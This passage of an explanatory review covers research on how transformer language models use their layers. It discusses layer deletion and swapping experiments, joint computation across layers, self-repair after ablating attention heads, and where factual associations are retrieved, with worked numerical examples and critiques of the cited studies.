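Training lowers the left side, so it favours layers whose additions make the sum on the right negative. This gives a mathematical meaning to iterative inference, the idea that each layer takes a small step that improves the current guess.

The formula is accurate only for small steps. Suppose h is a single number, the loss is (h − 3)² and h = 1. The loss is then 4 and its slope is −4. For a step of 0.1, the formula predicts a loss of 3.6, and the true value is 3.61. For a step of 4, it predicts −12, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. The true loss is still 4, because the step went in the right direction but overshot the minimum at h = 3 and landed at h = 5, which is just as far away.

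The formula also doesn't specify what each layer contributes. One layer could leave the guess unchanged and compute an intermediate result, such as "France", that lets a later layer improve the guess a lot.

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the angle between each block's output and the gradient in four residual image networks. The cosine of this angle was consistently negative, especially for later blocks. In two of the networks, the first few blocks made large changes, up to twice the length of the vector they received, and deleting them severely harmed performance. The later blocks made small changes and were mostly dispensable. Many of the pictures they corrected were borderline cases, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer. The researchers concluded that early blocks build new representations and later ones refine them, so even in image networks iterative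 inference described only some of the layers.

In an appendix to the tuned lens paper, Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers. In every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but that is far more than chance would produce, because they compared vectors for whole passages, with 8.4 million entries each. Only 5% of random pairs that long had a cosine below −0.0006.

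A cosine of −0.05 means that 0.05², or 0.25%, of the squared length of a layer's addition lies along the gradient. The rest could be almost anything, including results that only later layers use. But the low figure isn't strong evidence that layers mostly do something other than improve the prediction. The gradient depends on the actual next token, which isn't in the layer's input, so even if a layer only improved the prediction, its addition would often point well away from the ideal direction. The measurement supports the claim that layers tend to lower the loss, but doesn't show what else they do.

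### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

Belrose and colleagues also deleted each layer of Pythia 6.9B in turn. Only the first was crucial. Deleting any other layer made the predictions almost imperceptibly worse.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which have between 12 and 48 layers. Tested on a million tokens of text, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. That range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it made the models spread their predictions over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect on the Pythia models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

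Swapping two adjacent layers in the middle of the models did less harm than deleting one layer. The layer that runs too early doesn't receive what its neighbour would have added, yet it evidently still contributes something useful. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that the order of some operations doesn't matter, though they say more experiments are needed.

Lad and colleagues suggest two reasons why the GPT-2 models were more robust than the Pythia models. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so probably encourages redundancy. GPT-2's layers are also smaller. The largest GPT-2 and Pythia 1.4B have almost the same number of parameters, but GPT-2 has 48 layers and Pythia has 24, so deleting one layer of GPT-2 removes about half as much. The damage from deleting a layer therefore depends partly on how many layers the developers divided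 the model into.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements and proposed that language models work in four stages:

| Stage | Location | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention favours nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Work out what the text is about | Probes improve quickly, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
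| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn this information into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove what no longer helps the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The argument about Wolverhampton predicts the first stage. Lad and colleagues looked for attention heads that respond to words split into four tokens, and found one in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B. At the last token of such a word, the head attended most strongly to the word's first token, which it didn't do in ordinary sequences. This fits the prediction well, although they didn't remove the head to see whether the model needs it.

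To test for ensembling, they trained classifiers to predict from a few neurons whether the next token would be "-ing". Classifiers that read several neurons did better than those that read one, and sometimes better than the model itself. So information about this ending is spread over many neurons, as one would expect if each contributes a little to the prediction.

The deletions show fragile layers at the two ends and robust ones between them, which isn't enough to establish four stages. The boundary in the middle comes from the other measurements. The first layer's fragility is also poor evidence that it joins words. In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP run side by side, so the first MLP has access only to the current token and can't join it to others. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Without it, every later layer receives vectors unlike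 those it was trained on, so the model would fail whatever the first layer did.

The evidence from attention has a similar weakness. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out that later heads may give less weight to the last five tokens because they attend further back, or because they spread their attention over more tokens.

Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that some kinds of token may follow a different course. A revised version of the paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, still presents the stages as a hypothesis. That seems right to me, because the functions in the table are plausible guesses about what each region does, and deleting a layer can't confirm them.

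### Repeating, reversing and averaging layers

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged whole groups of middle layers, mainly in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They compare these layers to painters who each add a few strokes to the same canvas. Without any retraining, they tried five changes:

- skipping the group
- running it in reverse order
- running it in random order
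- giving every layer in the group the same input and averaging the results
- replacing every layer in the group with a copy of the model's centre layer

Random order did the least damage, followed by reverse order, averaging and skipping. In all four cases, performance on most tests declined gradually as the group grew. Copying the centre layer did by far the most damage, and quickly reduced the model to guessing.

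Running the middle layers in reverse order works better than skipping them, so the layers still help when reversed. They must therefore be able to use inputs quite unlike those they had in training. But they aren't interchangeable, because replacing them with copies of a single layer makes the network perform worse. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent information in a shared way but perform different functions on it.

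The copying experiment doesn't show how different those functions are. Sun and colleagues found that repeating one layer pushed the vectors further and further from their normal range. If a layer adds a certain direction to the stream, ten copies may add it ten times. A model could fail for that reason even if its layers computed closely related functions.

A similar problem affects their explanation of another result. Averaging worked better when they fed the result back through the same group several times, and the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the group. They suggest that some layers contribute only once others have added something, as a painter of wheels might wait for the body of a car. But averaging M layers gives

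h + (1/M) · Σ_l g_l(h)

so each layer's contribution shrinks to 1/M of its normal size. About M rounds would restore it, even if no layer depended on any other. Adding the contributions in a single round, without dividing by M, would help to separate the two explanations.

Order mattered most for mathematics and reasoning. In one example, a model with averaged layers had to find the cost of three sets of clothes. It set up the right calculations but got the arithmetic wrong, giving 50.50 for 16.50 × 3 instead of 49.50. Performance on commonsense questions fell much less. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2, but Pythia 6.9B was more sensitive, especially to changes in order.

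### What later layers contribute

If mathematics is the most sensitive to changes in the layers, it is a good place to look for layers that build on each other. Csordás and colleagues therefore used ten mathematical word problems to study Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added:

change = ‖normal addition − addition after the skip‖ / ‖normal addition‖

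They took the largest change over all positions and problems, because an average could hide a layer that the model needs only occasionally.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often considerably changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, but affected the model's predictions about as much. The later layers therefore seem to matter to the predictions while depending little on each other's results.

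Csordás and colleagues then skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effects only at later positions. Layers in the second half now had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. These layers mattered for predicting the next token but hardly at all for later ones. The logit lens readings also began to approach the final prediction at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction.

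Some decline in influence towards the top is inevitable, because few layers remain to use a late layer's output. But 39 more layers can use the output of layer 41, so the architecture doesn't explain why the influence falls so sharply near the middle.

A designer might have done the same thing, because results that other positions need should be ready early. But one could equally argue that a good design wouldn't spend half its layers refining one prediction, and Csordás and colleagues call this surprising and seemingly wasteful. Yet they found that, among 132 open models, deeper ones tended to perform better even after accounting for width.

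Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its late layers also had less effect on future tokens, but its early layers seemed to make little use of one another's results from earlier positions. Such use began at around layer 40, where a single layer brought together most of the information from earlier in the text. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found another exception among models that read proteins as sequences of amino acids. In most of them, skipping late layers barely changed later computation, but in ESM3 the weakest effects came mainly from the earliest layers.

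### The same relative depth

A deeper model might use its extra layers to compute things that a shallower model can't, or it might do the same work in smaller steps. To test this, Csordás and colleagues compared two models from the older Qwen 2.5 series, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's vectors from the small model's. Layers matched best at similar relative depths, so a layer halfway up one model corresponded best to a layer halfway up the other. They concluded that the large model is more like a stretched version of the small one than one that does entirely new computations.

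The paper acknowledges that it tests only one pair of models, since training the maps took 80 days of processor time. The diagonal could also appear simply because both models' vectors change gradually from the current token to the prediction. Layers at the same relative depth would then match best whatever the models compute on the way. New computations in the large model would appear in the part of its vectors that the maps failed to predict, so the size of that error matters more than which layers have the least of it.

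The follow-up paper *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that the change from building features to refining them came at about the same relative depth in models of different sizes, though slightly later in larger models by two measures based on predictions. This supports the more limited claim that a general argument can predict roughly what fraction of a model's layers come before the change better than it can predict the layer number.

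### What layers compute only together

All these experiments change layers and then measure the damage. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, tried to isolate the part of a computation that exists only when several layers are present. For two layers, they compare what the second adds after the first has run with what it would add alone:

joint part = g_2(h + g_1(h)) − g_2(h)

Suppose the stream contains a single number, h = 1. The first layer always adds 1, so g_1(h) = 1, and the second adds the square of its input, so g_2(h) = h². With both layers, the first raises the stream to 2 and the second adds 4, bringing it to 6. Without the first layer, the second would have added 1. The joint part is therefore 4 − 1 = 3. If the second layer added the same amount for every input, the joint part would be zero.

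We can get the same answer from the results with both layers, each layer alone and neither:

6 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 3

This version extends to larger groups. For three layers, the calculation starts with the result for all three, subtracts the result for each pair, adds the result for each single layer and subtracts the original input. The remainder is the part that no smaller group can explain. A group of k layers requires 2^k runs, and Kim and Lim stopped at six layers.

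Dependence in this sense needn't involve anything sophisticated. Add a third layer that simply doubles the stream, so that g_3(h) = h. The joint part of all three layers is then

12 − (6 + 4 + 4) + (2 + 2 + 2) − 1 = 3

although the third layer only copied what was already there.

Kim and Lim measured groups of neighbouring layers in seven models, using copies saved during training. They divided the size of the joint part by the size of what the last layer in the group actually added, which would give 3/4 in the two-layer example. The table shows the averages for two of the models:

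| Layers in the group | Pythia 6.9B, untrained | Pythia 6.9B, last copy | Amber 7B, first copy | Amber 7B, last copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.40 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The joint part grew in every model and for every group size, by factors of 1.62 to 64.4. In Pythia 1.4B, the growth began only after about 2 billion tokens of training. Untrained layers already depend on each other a little, but training made the dependence much stronger.

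The figures can exceed 1, so they aren't percentages of a layer's work. For six layers, the joint part combines 32 versions of the last layer's addition, half with a minus sign. If these versions were equally large and unrelated, the result would be about √32, or 5.7, times the size of one version. Most of the versions come from runs with layers missing, so a high figure could partly reflect erratic responses to unfamiliar inputs. Kim and Lim mention these artificial states as a limitation. The figures for pairs are less affected by this problem, and they grew by factors of 1.62 to 2.05.

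To test whether the joint part matters, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the stream and let the remaining layers run as usual. In the two-layer example, this would turn 6 into 3, the result if each layer had added 1 independently. For comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same size. They measured the damage with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between.

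Removing the joint part did more harm than the random vector did in all 35 combinations of model and group size. For three layers of Pythia 6.9B, removing the joint part multiplied perplexity by 809, while the random vector doubled it. In Amber 7B, the corresponding factors were just 1.8 and 1.05.

A random vector is a lenient comparison, because most directions in such a large space have little effect on a model. A joint part from a different text, scaled to the same size, would be a stricter comparison. The factor of 809 is suspiciously high. Kim and Lim removed some groups of three whole layers from the same model, and the largest increase in perplexity they report was from 19.3 to 4,858.9, a factor of about 252. Some of the damage from subtracting the joint part may therefore occur because the later layers can't handle the resulting vectors. The experiment is still good evidence against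 the idea that layers make independent refinements, particularly because the result had the same sign every time.

This fits the findings of Csordás and colleagues better than it first appears to. Kim and Lim found that the joint parts in Pythia 410M were concentrated in the early middle layers, and Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the first half build on each other most. However, the two studies used different models, and Kim and Lim measured only neighbouring layers, while Csordás and colleagues found strong interactions between some distant layers.

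### Why surviving a deletion proves little

A network can often do without any one of several layers even if they have quite different functions, so the deletion experiments don't establish that the middle layers all do much the same thing. Suppose that five layers each add one point to the score of the correct token, one because of the grammar, another because of the topic, and so on, and that the best alternative has three points. Deleting any one of the five layers leaves the correct token ahead by four points to three, so accuracy doesn't change.

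A layer may also have a function that few texts require. If a model needs the layer for one token in 50, deleting it lowers average accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, even if all those predictions fail. Sun and colleagues' results for arithmetic show how much the choice of test can matter. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), which studies models for tables of data, warns anyone who uses deletions to interpret a network that later layers can also make up for a missing one.

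Lad and colleagues compared layers' outputs more directly by swapping two neighbours and checking whether each component added its own usual output or that of the component it replaced. In the second of their proposed stages, an MLP that ran one place early produced something closer to its neighbour's usual output than to its own, which supports the idea that neighbouring layers do overlapping work. In the third stage, the MLPs kept producing their own usual output, which was nearly at a right angle to their neighbours'. Models also keep working when one of these layers is deleted, even though the layers clearly contribute different things.

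Similar vectors before and after a layer don't show that the layer can be removed safely either. Kim and Lim removed blocks of two to four layers from Amber 7B, which had a perplexity of 11.0. Removing the blocks with the most similar vectors before and after them raised perplexity to between 32.1 and 55.7. Removing the blocks with the least similar vectors did less damage at every block size, raising perplexity to between 25.7 and 34.8. Similarity was a much better guide to which blocks to remove in the Pythia models.

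### Naming one layer as the site

Joint dependence also makes it harder to say which layer performs a function. In the two-layer example, the layers together raise the stream from 1 to 6, an increase of 5. Deleting either layer reduces the result to 2, so each layer seems responsible for 4 of the 5 points. These add up to 8 because the 3 points that depend on both layers are counted twice. If we instead measure what each layer adds alone, we get 1 point per layer, which leaves those 3 points out.

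The second layer adds the 4, so it is reasonable to call it the site if the question is where the result first appears in the stream. But it adds the 4 only when the first layer has done its part, which makes it a poor choice of layer to transplant, edit or monitor by itself. Similarly, in the induction task, the copying happens in the second layer but depends on labels from the first.

This doesn't make every claim about location meaningless. Nearly all layers depend on earlier ones to some extent, and a claim can still specify a group of layers, or say which layer adds a certain piece of information given what came before. To find out which kind of claim is appropriate for Wolverhampton, we could run the attention-blocking test on layer 1, on layer 2 and on both, and compare the losses in accuracy:

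| Loss from blocking layer 1 | Loss from blocking layer 2 | Loss from blocking both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 20 points | The layers make separate contributions |
| 20 points | 20 points | 20 points | Both layers are necessary steps in one computation |
| 0 points | 0 points | 20 points | Either layer can do the joining without the other |

In the first two cases, blocking only layer 2 would support the claim that the pieces join in layer 2, and in the third it would count against that claim, even though layer 1 matters as much as layer 2 in all three.

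## Removing a part and watching the others respond

If a network has a limited number of parts and training makes good use of them, we might expect it to have no spares. Removing the part that performs a function should then remove the function. Networks often still work after losing a whole layer, but a layer does many things at once. A fairer test is to remove only the few attention heads that do one narrow task.

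### Heads that took over

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It gave the right name a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of sentences. On average, the right name scored 3.56 points higher, a gap we can call the lead.

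One way to do the task is to list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this. Some detect that "John" is a repeat. Others pass this information to the last position, where it steers attention away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The researchers then removed the name movers by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. This erases which name a head is copying but keeps whatever is the same in every sentence. They didn't set the outputs to zero because later parts of the network may rely on a head's usual output even when it carries no information about the names.

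Removing all three name movers reduced the lead by only 5%. Other heads had started to copy "Mary". Wang and colleagues labeled eight of them backup name movers, though the number depends on a cutoff they call arbitrary. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while two attended equally to both names.

The removal also affected two "negative" heads that normally lower the score of the name they attend to. One now lowered the score of "Mary" less, and the other began to raise it. So the small drop of 5% combines at least two changes, because other heads also started helping to predict "Mary".

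Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from GPT-2's training with dropout. This is a sensible design argument, because a network that keeps losing parts during training ought to have backups.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that was trained without dropout. Dropout may still have encouraged backups in GPT-2, but it can't be the only cause of them.

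The researchers used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with the one it produced on another prompt, and repeated this with 15 different prompts. They compared two measures of the layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's score when it passes straight through the unembedding. The total effect is how much the score changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers respond.

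McGrath and colleagues found that ablating most layers did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct effect alone would have done. We would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information they might need.

The later layers were compensating for the ablated ones. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLPs also helped compensate. They normally lower the score of the model's top answer, which the researchers call erasure, and after an ablation they lowered it less. At the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, attention and the MLPs together restored about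 70% of the lost score. The MLPs' share grew with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost the whole response.

McGrath and colleagues remark that having backup parts protects the model against damage that never occurs in use, and so "appears to be a waste of parameters". They conjecture that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, in which case backups would help the network keep learning. This keeps the assumption of good design by placing the benefit in a period that nobody observed, so it needs a separate test. One could check copies of models saved during training for parts that suddenly fail, and see whether models with more such failures develop more backups.

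### Parts that were holding the answer back

The late MLPs and the negative heads suggest that some of the repair may not involve spares. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of GPT-2 small's negative heads does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers the word's score, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect and improves the model's predictions overall, even though it lowers the score of the right answer in the sentences about Mary and John.

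The head suppresses a word only when earlier parts promote it. Suppose a name mover adds 3 points to Mary's lead and the head responds by taking away 2, leaving a lead of 1. If we remove the name mover, its 3 points disappear, but so does the penalty of 2, and the lead falls to 0. From the ablation, we would credit the name mover with 1 point, though it contributed 3. Yet no other part has taken over its work, because there is no lead left.

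McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the later heads' response in the Mary-and-John task to the two negative heads. When a name mover copies a name, its output makes the negative heads attend to that name more, so without that output they suppress the name less. The backup heads respond through a different mechanism. The name mover's output makes them attend to the name less, so they copy it more when that output is removed.

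Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced the same kind of release to individual neurons, which they call anti-erasure neurons. They ablated a head in each of four models and examined the last MLP, using the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. A few neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that contributed most varied across tokens. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

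### Repair by arithmetic

Rushing and Nanda also found that the rescaling step before the unembedding repairs some of the damage. This step divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the vector is (4, 3) and only the first number counts towards the correct token. The length is 5, so the score is 4/5 = 0.8. Now remove a head that had added (1, 0), which leaves (3, 3). If the model still divided by 5, the score would drop to 0.6. But the new vector is only about 4.24 long, so the score is about 0.71. The rescaling has made up for more than half of the loss without any change in another head or neuron.

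They estimate that this effect can restore around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average, in many layers. They treat the figure as rough because they had to cap each percentage between 0 and 100 to get a usable average. This form of repair still matters for design arguments because it is a by-product of a step that developers added for other reasons.

The amount of repair was also very noisy. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text, and found repair in many of the later layers. But for the same head, the repair might be almost zero on one token and exceed the head's entire contribution on another, so that the model did better without the head. For some heads, there was no clear relation between how much they contributed and how much damage removing them did. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

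### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts that seem to repair the damage already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal ends that opposition. They add that an ordinary ablation changes the signal by a different amount in each text, which would make even a regular response look erratic.

Researchers wrote pairs of statements that differ in one detail, so that one is true and the other false. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to label each statement "True" or "False". In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that had a large effect on its answers. Replacing these neurons' activations with their activations from the opposite statement removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the model's preference for the right answers.

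The dose, λ, measures how far the core is changed. At λ = 1 a core neuron keeps its own value, at λ = −1 it takes its value from the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. Suppose the neuron's value is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner. Halfway is 4, so setting the neuron's value to 0, the simplest kind of ablation, is a dose of −2, which moves it past its value for the false statement. For another pair, with values of 5 and 4, setting the neuron's value to 0 is a dose of −9. The same ablation can therefore be a much more extreme change for one text than for another.

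The researchers then measured how much each later neuron, or other direction in the residual stream, contributed to the right answer at each dose. To do this, they replaced its activation with the one from the partner statement, while the core stayed at the chosen dose, and recorded how far the preference for the right answer fell. The contributions approximately followed the formula

E(λ) = own + γλ

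Here "own" is what the neuron contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. They call the neuron a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if it is positive. For one neuron in Gemma, on true statements, "own" is about −0.33 and γ about −0.73. It contributes −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the core is neutral, and +0.40 when the core has its opposite value. The contribution of a spare that switches on only when needed would instead stay constant until the core's signal had fallen far enough, and then jump.

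Of the 81 later directions the researchers examined, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. A nonzero slope shows that a direction responds to the core, but not that the response is linear. To check the shape, the researchers fitted lines to three doses and predicted the results at two doses in between. The lines captured 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A slightly curved line predicted the same points considerably better, as did joining the neighbouring measurements. Beyond λ = −1 the response levelled off and the formula failed. The formula is best treated as a good approximation to a smooth response over a limited range.

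Even the smoothness is less decisive than it looks, because each point averages about 500 pairs of statements. If a neuron switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, the average could rise just as smoothly. Plotting individual pairs would help settle this.

The experiment also covers only one task with a one-word answer. The researchers chose directions whose weights link them to words about truth or falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different elsewhere in these models. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out parts that become active only after an ablation.

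### Opposition or a spare?

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their formula on the Mary-and-John task, using two of GPT-2 small's name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads that the core could affect followed it, all with negative slopes. The suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues had studied had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. Five of the others were backup name movers, with slopes no steeper than −0.13. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that what looked like backup was the release of an influence already present in the intact model.

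But a negative slope doesn't show that a part was opposing anything. The suppressing head in the example above contributes −2 when the name mover is active (λ = 1) and 0 when its signal is gone (λ = 0), so "own" is 0 and γ is −2. A pure backup might contribute 0 when the name mover is active and +2 when its signal is gone, so "own" is 2 but γ is also −2. To tell the two apart, we need to know what the part contributes before any intervention.

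Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this for the eight backup heads. In the intact model, the heads together directly added 0.57 to the right name's lead. After the researchers removed the name movers, they added 1.68. The comparison with Ahmad and colleagues' results isn't exact, because Ahmad and colleagues also count effects that pass through later parts. But it suggests that their account fits the suppressing head better than the backups, which can respond gradually to the name movers without working against them.

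The difference matters because very different arrangements can make one ablation look equally harmless. In redundant computation, two or more parts can each supply the same result. In distributed computation, many parts each supply a share. In standing opposition, a part normally cancels some of another part's contribution. In these made-up cases, removing part A always lowers the output by 1:

| Arrangement | Intact output | Without A | Without B | Without A and B | Without A, B frozen |
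|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: A adds 3, and B adds 2 only if A is missing | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Standing opposition: A adds 3, and B responds by taking away 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Distributed: A, B and C each add 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Freezing B means holding it at its output from the intact run so that it can't respond to the loss of A. If removing A does more damage when B is frozen, B must have been compensating, but this doesn't show whether B was a spare or was opposing A. To find out, we can remove B alone and see whether the output rises, which means B was opposing A, stays the same, which means B was an idle spare, or falls, which means B was supplying a share. Removing both parts also helps to distinguish a spare from a part that supplies a share. The joint damage is greater than the sum of the two separate losses if the parts are redundant, and equal to it if each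 supplies a share.

Real components can mix these patterns, but Gong and colleagues found strong evidence of redundancy among the name movers. Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers removed only the main heads and froze the backups, the lead fell by a further 0.57 points.

They also studied how to find backups. They prove that a perfectly idle backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every measurement of single parts in the intact model. Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each head, both with the main heads present and with them gone, and looks for heads whose effect is larger when the main heads are gone. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they replaced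 the name movers with other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than guessing. The backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

### How the mixture changes with size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured several forms of repair in the same models. For the Mary-and-John task, they divided the damage from removing heads as follows:

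fall in the lead = direct contribution lost − suppression released − net response of all other parts − effect of normalisation

In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, researchers removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the name. The rest of the model made up for 0.97 points of the loss. Released suppression supplied 0.32 of this and the other parts 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. So neither spares nor released suppression alone can explain all the repair in this model. The 0.51 may also include some released suppression, such as an MLP that erases less after the damage, because it covers every MLP and every head that the researchers hadn't identified as a suppressor.

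They then compared Pythia models of different sizes, adjusting for how much the removed heads contributed. When the direct loss was 0.5 points, the model with 410 million parameters recovered 0.55 points and did slightly better than before, while the model with 12 billion parameters recovered only about 0.12. One reason is that the smaller model normally suppresses the right name more, by about 25% of the lead compared with 5% in the larger model, so it has more suppression to reduce when heads are removed. McGrath and colleagues' figure of 70% came from a different task and from ablating whole attention layers, so none of these numbers is a general rate of repair.

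The large model still had backups. In a test with a direct loss of about 0.85 points, the changes in its other heads added up to a gain of only 0.07. But when the researchers froze the heads that had responded most helpfully, the damage grew by 0.30. The backup in the largest model is spread over many heads. It took 34 of them to cover 90% of the helpful response, compared with only one in the model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that harmful changes in some heads may hide the helpful changes in others, but they haven't tested this.

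These experiments also qualify the remark that models are never damaged this way in use, because developers often compress models by storing their weights less precisely. When Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in the 410-million-parameter model very imprecisely, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 points but the lead fell by only 0.54. Repair can therefore be useful in compressed models, but that can't explain why training produced it, since the compression came after training.

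### What happens to "the function is here"

Suppose someone claims that GPT-2 small copies the name in its three name movers. If there is redundancy, the claim is true of normal operation, but the copying can also happen elsewhere, so removing those heads wouldn't stop the model from answering "Mary". If the computation is distributed, the copying happens in a larger group of heads than the claim says. Under standing opposition, the name movers may do all the copying even though removing them does little damage, but a prediction of how strongly the model will favour "Mary" would have to include the suppressing heads. Repair by normalisation only makes the name movers look less important than they are, and doesn't add another place where the copying happens.

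Even efficient training can leave a network with parts that look like spares. Wang and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to preserve perfect duplicates, but parts with different jobs may well overlap on one narrow task. Rushing and Nanda report that on ordinary text the "backup" heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. The backups also started copying names when the researchers gave them the vectors that the name movers normally read. A head that looks like a spare in sentences about Mary and John may therefore be active in other sentences.

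Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it also signals that it is done. If that head is removed, the signal is absent and a later head does the job. This would be a form of iterative inference, and repair would follow from how the layers work together. Rushing and Nanda also give evidence against this as a general rule. For example, induction heads didn't seem to get repaired, perhaps because the model always needs them.

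Researchers can't easily tell when a list of sites is complete. Wang and colleagues tested their list of 26 heads, which includes the backups, by removing the same heads from the full model and from a version in which only those 26 worked normally. If the list were complete, the two models should have behaved alike after each removal. They did when the researchers removed heads at random or removed a whole type of head, such as the name movers. But when the researchers searched for combinations that would expose a difference, they found some where the two models' leads differed by up to 3.09 points, or 87% of the original lead. Most of these combinations mixed several types of head and had no obvious interpretation, so a researcher who removed only the parts that made sense together would have missed them.

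## Where facts are found and where they can be edited

Several experiments support Nanda's account of how a language model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", in which the model has already looked up many facts about Jordan at his name. Fetching the sport that early would seem premature, because the text might go on to mention his team or birthplace instead. A program that answers questions from a database fetches the one fact it needs after receiving the whole question. A language model that worked like this would look up "basketball" only after reading to the end of the prompt.

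### Looking up facts at the name

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and the largest GPT-2, using about 1,200 prompts for each. They applied the logit lens at the last token of the subject and listed the 50 top-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens were uncommon words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing the output of ten consecutive early MLPs at that position cut this share by about 88% in GPT-2, while removing attention output cut it by less than 30%.

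The model still has to pick out the right fact. When Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the subject in a group of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered the probability most in earlier layers, by 35% to 45%. They concluded that the question reaches the final position first, and that attention then extracts the matching fact from the subject.

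Words from Wikipedia could be loose associations, so the lens doesn't show that the model has retrieved a particular fact. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind, tested this more directly with 1,500 athletes whose sports Pythia 2.8B could name. By layer 6, a simple classifier could identify the correct sport from the model's activations at the last token of the name about 90% of the time. The prompts began with an example about golf, which might have primed the model to retrieve sports, so the researchers also tested each name alone. Accuracy fell only a little, so the model looks up an athlete's sport even when the text doesn't mention sports.

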